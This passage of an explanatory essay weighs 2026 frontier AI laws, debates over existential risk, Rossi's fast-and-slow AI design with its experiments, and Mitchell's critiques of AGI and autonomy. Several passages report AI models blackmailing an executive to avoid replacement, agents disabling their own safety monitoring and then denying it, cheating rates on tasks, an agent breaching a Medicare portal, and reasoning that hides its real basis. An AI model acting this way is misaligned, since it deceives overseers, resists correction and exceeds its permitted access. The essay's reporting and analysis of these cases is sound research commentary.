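Legislators have meanwhile written new laws specifically for AI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe three state laws on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for the European Union's AI Act.

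| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
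| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of AI in sensitive areas, including hiring | Manage risks, check data, keep records and provide human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

The state laws make a voluntary practice mandatory. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and other developers followed before any state required one. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty, which Calo said ethics lacked. But the developer still writes most of the framework's content, and the penalties are small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

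This history also supports voluntary standards. Companies had frameworks in use about two years before California passed its law, so legislators could copy something that already existed. Early laws can also regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, sorting systems mainly by their intended use, and after ChatGPT appeared legislators had to add rules for models with no single use. They have now postponed the duties for high-risk systems. A company can change its own standard in a week, but it can weaken the standard just as quickly. Voluntary rules are therefore most useful for trying things out, and least useful when a company would lose its lead by keeping a promise.

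The three state laws would do little for Mobley, because they mainly concern catastrophes such as large-scale loss of life. The EU's duties for high-risk systems cover hiring software, but legislators postponed those duties. In 2026, civil rights law from the 1960s was still a job applicant's best protection against a biased system, and much of the new American law dealt with a danger Calo had thought remote.

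### The dispute over existential risk

Calo devoted the last part of his essay to what he called the "oddly tenacious" fear that AI threatens humanity's existence. He didn't expect such a threat in the foreseeable future. He wrote that nothing in AI research pointed towards machines with the full intelligence of even a lower mammal, and that most of the people raising the alarm had no experience in the field. He also cited a remark by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI, that computers have no testosterone, to argue that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily want power.

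Calo then considered how AI might cause a catastrophe, and dismissed deliberate murder by machines as science fiction. He also doubted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a system that is told to make paperclips and destroys the Earth for materials. He thought it unlikely that a machine could be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and yet clever enough to outwit humanity. He worried more about people using AI to attack nuclear security or incite violence, but saw few ways this could lead to extinction.

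He said his strongest argument was that attention given to a remote danger cannot go to harms that are already happening. But he acknowledged that a small chance of such a large loss deserves some attention.

The argument from expertise has weakened the most. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. LeCun still disagreed with them, but the worry could no longer be attributed to outsiders. The argument that there is no path to such machines has also lost much of its force. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A system that can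 do this can be dangerous even though it may still lack some of a rat's abilities.

Bostrom's supporters also have an answer on the paperclips, which is that how well a system pursues goals is separate from which goals it has, so a machine could understand exactly what people meant and still not be built to act on it. It could also resist being switched off without any lust for power, because a machine can reach almost any goal more easily while it is running. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers placed 16 models in invented companies, where some of them blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The scenarios left the models few other options, so the result is poor evidence of how often this would happen in practice. ABC News later reported real cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), in which two agents treated routine instructions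 as permission to weaken their safety monitoring and one then falsely denied it.

These incidents are far less serious than extinction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 and agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the company's misaligned models was low. But it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and had less confidence in the safeguards. If METR is right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as the models improve.

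Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi directly tested whether discussing existential risk draws attention away from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. The experiments don't refute Calo, because he was mainly concerned with policymakers and research money, which are scarcer than public concern. California, at least, has acted on both present harms and catastrophic risks. Its rules on discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025, a few months before SB 53, its law on catastrophic AI risks.

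Some legal tools serve both concerns. An independent auditor with access to a model can test it for unequal treatment and for dangerous abilities, and the hurdles that Calo wanted to remove obstruct both kinds of test. Incident reports and whistleblower protection could also serve both if legislators defined them broadly enough, but SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, so a worker who reported a biased hiring model would have to rely on other laws. Lawsuits after the fact are much less useful against existential risk. Mobley can seek compensation from Workday in court, but nobody could sue after an extinction, so the law would have to prevent it.

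## Rossi's case that more general AI can be more trustworthy

Calo wanted government to do what ethical principles could not. Rossi agreed that for a company "principles are just the first step", but she also thought the technology itself had to change. Her title combined "more general" and "trustworthy" AI, two aims that people often see as conflicting.

HackerNoon's *Artificial Intelligence Drawing Inspiration from Human Capabilities* contains an automatic transcript of most of Rossi's talk. She described an "ecosystem of trust" with two parts. People need systems that are accurate, fair, robust on unfamiliar data and able to explain themselves. They also need developers who disclose their choices, build diverse teams and work under some governance inside the company. She credited Mitchell with several of these points and said IBM had its own version of the model card. Rossi thought trust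 required both parts, and that better conduct by developers would not be enough because current AI was "not there yet" on the properties that trust requires.

The clip breaks off there. The following reconstruction of her proposal relies on *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020), which she co-wrote with Booch, Fabiano and others, and she may have put things differently at the panel.

### Two kinds of thinking, two kinds of program

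In Kahneman's account, System 1 produces quick, intuitive and often unconscious judgements, as when someone grabs a falling cup. System 2 is slow and requires full attention, as in long multiplication. Practice can move a task from System 2 to System 1, which is how reading becomes effortless.

Booch and colleagues drew a "very loose parallel" between Systems 1 and 2 and the two main traditions of AI research. Machine learning resembles System 1 because it builds quick but sometimes biased models from data. Symbolic AI, in which programs apply logic and search to explicit facts and rules, resembles System 2. The group wanted machines to have both, plus a form of introspection, or metacognition, to decide which to use. They suggested switching to slow reasoning when the fast method has found no answer, when a mistake would be dangerous, or when someone else needs an explanation.

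The paper doesn't explicitly discuss trust, but the last two occasions suggest how the argument would go. Suppose a bank's neural network predicts that an applicant will default on a loan. A slow component could check the application against the bank's written lending rules and report that she failed the one on existing debt. The rules may still be unfair, but she can then dispute the figure or the rule, which is hard to do with only a score. Generality matters for unusual applicants. A network will produce a score even for someone unlike anyone in its training data. A system that detects unfamiliar cases can slow down instead, which makes it both more general and safer to rely on.

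### Kahneman's objection

Montreal.AI's page lists Kahneman's talk as "System 1 is not non-symbolic". In the clip that HackerNoon transcribed, he says the main difference is that System 1 is something that happens to you, while System 2 is something you do. System 1 includes highly practised skills. Intuitive thoughts arrive in words, so System 1 also "knows language" and can't be merely non-symbolic.

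Kahneman argued that System 1 holds a model of the world. People are surprised automatically, and surprise requires comparing what happened with what would have been normal. He concluded that common sense and an understanding of causes belong to System 1.

Some experiments find that System 1 can be logical too. The British Psychological Society describes four by Bence Bago and Wim De Neys, with hundreds of participants. In one puzzle, a group contains 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers, and participants judge whether a strong member is more likely to be a technician or a boxer. The logical answer is a technician, although "boxer" is tempting. If all five boxers and a tenth of the technicians are strong, there are about 100 strong technicians and 5 strong boxers. Bago and De Neys found that people often reach the logical answer by intuition alone, and that System 2 seldom has to correct System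 1.

Booch and colleagues had already conceded part of this when they wrote that human System 1 grasps basic causality and has common sense, and that machine learning did not. This weakens their plan more than they acknowledged, because if common sense belongs to the fast system, attaching a logical reasoner to a neural network is an odd way to supply it.

An AI system can usefully combine a method that needs little compute, one that needs more, and a rule for choosing between them, however the human mind works. Later writers have applied the labels System 1 and System 2 freely, mostly to indicate speed and compute use. In 2025 Rossi's own group used an ordinary language model as System 1 and a reasoning model, also a neural network, as System 2. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls all large language models System 2 machines because they produce text one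 piece at a time.

### One problem, step by step

The group called its design SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI". A second paper with the main title *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes the general scheme. A fast solver always answers first, drawing on past experience. A metacognitive module then decides whether to accept the answer, and calls a slow solver only if the expected improvement justifies the extra resources.

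In *Fast and Slow Planning*, Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023) turned this into a working program for planning, the task of finding a series of actions that reaches a goal. One of its fast solvers reuses the plan from the most similar past problem, and another is Plansformer, a language model trained on planning problems. For block-stacking puzzles, the slow solver is Fast Downward, an established program that searches for a plan.

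This invented example applies their rules at the default settings. A robot arm has 60 seconds to plan how to rearrange ten blocks to meet four goals. The fast solver has handled 30 such problems, and its plans met 80% of the goals on average.

1. The fast solver proposes a plan and reports a confidence of 0.70.
2. The module multiplies this by the solver's track record, 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. The threshold is 0.60, so a second, more careful phase begins.
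3. Problems this difficult have taken 12 seconds on average, so slow reasoning has an estimated cost of 12/60, or 0.20. If the cost were above 1, there would be no time for it.
4. The module gives the fast plan a 4% chance of a trial anyway, to build up experience. This time the chance doesn't come up.
5. The module checks the fast plan and finds that it meets three of the four goals, or 0.75. It discounts this by the track record to get 0.60. The slow solver's value is 1 − (0.20 × 0.40) = 0.92, which is higher, so the module calls it.
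6. Fast Downward searches for a complete plan. If it runs out of time, the system returns the three-goal plan.

With a confidence of 0.80, the fast plan would have passed at step 2 (0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64). By default, the system accepts any plan that meets at least half the goals, so it would have returned this one with one goal unmet and never tried the slow solver. Users can require a plan to meet every goal.

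The rules omit two of the three occasions for slow thinking from 2020, the two that connected the idea to trust. They include confidence, past accuracy and time, but not how dangerous a mistake would be on this particular problem or whether anyone needs an explanation. A user can still make the whole system more cautious by raising the 0.60 threshold.

### What the experiments found

Fabiano and colleagues tested the program on 700 block problems and on 240 harder puzzles about a coin in a box, in which the planner must track what several agents know about each other's knowledge. The slow solver for the coin puzzles was the planner EFP 2.0. In the table, "solved" means a plan met at least half the goals, and the averages include failures.

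| Problems | System | Solved | Average time | Average share of goals met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 block problems | Fast Downward alone | 586 | 12.3 s | 0.84 |
| 700 block problems | Fast and slow, most solved | 671 | 18.5 s | 0.90 |
| 240 coin puzzles | EFP 2.0 alone | 149 | 42.7 s | 0.62 |
| 240 coin puzzles | Fast and slow, most solved | 222 | 14.5 s | 0.81 |
| 240 coin puzzles | Fast and slow, old plans picked at random | 181 | 27.8 s | 0.66 |

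The apparent clear win in the block result comes mostly from the generous definition of "solved". Even allowing for rounding, an average of 0.90 over 700 problems means that at least 75 of the 671 plans missed some goals. The combined system therefore fully solved at most 596 problems, ten more than Fast Downward, and it was slower on average.

The coin result is better, because the combined system took about a third of the time. By the same reasoning, it fully solved at most 169 puzzles, compared with 149. But reusing old plans at random raised the number solved from 149 to 181, so a good part of the gain did not require recognising similar problems. A partial plan can still be useful, particularly because some of the problems had no complete solution.

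Rossi's group later replaced the planners with language models. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, gave a small language model up to 15 attempts at a problem. After each failure, it received feedback from a checking program on what was wrong. If it still failed, a small reasoning model took over. This system repaired 70% of faulty Python programs and 73% of faulty C++ programs, while the reasoning model alone repaired 37% and 40%. On a puzzle about colouring 25 points so that no two connected points match, the system scored 42% and the reasoning model 2%.

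The comparison is better evidence about the effect of the checker than about fast and slow thinking. The reasoning model working alone got no feedback, and for the programs, the tests that supplied the feedback also determined whether a repair counted as a success. Khandelwal and colleagues chose tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and no comparable checker exists for whether a person deserves parole.

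Fabiano, without Rossi, has since applied the design to robots. In *Dual Process Motion Planning*, Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026) describe a system that accepts a neural network's route only if a simulation shows that it reaches the goal without a collision. The network alone succeeded 36% of the time. A slow planner alone succeeded 84.8% of the time and took 5.7 seconds on average, while the two combined succeeded 85.1% of the time and took 5.0 seconds. With another planner that was already quick, adding the network raised success from 82.0% to 84.1% but took about 50% longer.

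This is the best evidence for Rossi's idea, since strict checking made an unreliable component usable. But the check covered only collisions and arrival, so the accepted routes were often longer or passed closer to obstacles than the slow planner's.

### Reasoning models and trustworthy behaviour

In 2020, Booch and colleagues thought that combining machine learning with symbolic AI was the most promising route to the abilities AI lacked. Today's reasoning models mostly use the same neural network for both quick and slow work, and they deliberate by writing out intermediate steps. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the view that such reasoning needs a separate symbolic solver. Symbolic AI turned out to be needed more for trusting answers than for finding them. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that check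 is why mathematicians could accept 17 million lines so quickly.

The written steps are a weaker basis for trust. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the experiment shows that a model can give a fluent explanation that omits the real reason for its answer. The bank's applicant would then be disputing a reason that wasn't behind the decision.

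Behaviour is a separate matter from explanation. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis had ranked those three models at the top for general ability. Two weaker models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs.

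These figures show that a very capable model can also be comparatively honest. They don't show that ability produces honesty, because the companies with the strongest models may also work hardest at training them not to cheat. Astra and Fable both ranked above Neon for ability, yet Fable cheated about five times as often as Astra, so something besides ability matters.

An AI's ability also affects how much damage a rare lapse can do. Fortune reported that by October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In one of them, according to Information Age, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. A weaker agent might have tried the same thing and failed. I would not assume that risk falls with the rate of misconduct unless the harm from each case stays about the same.

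### Mitchell's case against general and autonomous AI

Mitchell, who later joined the AI company Hugging Face, co-wrote two papers in 2025 that challenge the goal of generality and the freedom given to capable systems.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues including Mitchell argued in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus, because people who say they are working towards it want different things. They used the term "generality debt" to describe how researchers who aim at a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how anyone would know that it works. They doubted that the field should have a single north star, like the next one Li had looked for when she opened the evening in 2020, and wanted researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people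 help choose them.

The 2020 proposal is open to this criticism, because Booch and colleagues wanted machines able "to solve any challenge that comes their way", and nobody could tell when that goal had been met. But generality as a property is easier to defend than AGI as a goal. A hiring system that can assess an unusual career is more general than one that can't, and also fairer to the applicant. General-purpose models have also produced specific results, for example in mathematics, that researchers with narrower goals had not reached.

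In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues ranked systems by how much control people give up, from models whose output has no effect on the program's next step, up to agents that write and run new code without human constraints. They argued that the risks to people grow with each level, since an agent that acts on its own can leak private data or make a payment by mistake. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed Soviet missiles approaching and people caught the mistake by comparing separate warning systems.

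A single scale of autonomy doesn't account for what an agent can access. An agent that writes its own code in a sealed test environment may be less dangerous than one that follows a fixed procedure with access to a hospital's records. People also tend to approve requests by habit when there are hundreds a day, so keeping a human in charge can become a formality. These replies are reasons to limit access rather than ban autonomy, but they don't refute Mitchell's main point, which the Medicare breach supports. The 1980 alarm also fits Rossi's design fairly well, because a second, independent check helped, although SOFAI never included a person as one of its slow solvers.

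Researchers' opinions in early 2025 gave some support to both Rossi and Mitchell. Rossi chaired the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, whose report drew on a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which is consistent with Rossi's view that AI needed something more. 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, as Mitchell would. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems. The survey predates the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which might well have lowered the 76%. Those results give less reason to revise the 77%, since that figure concerns what researchers should aim for.
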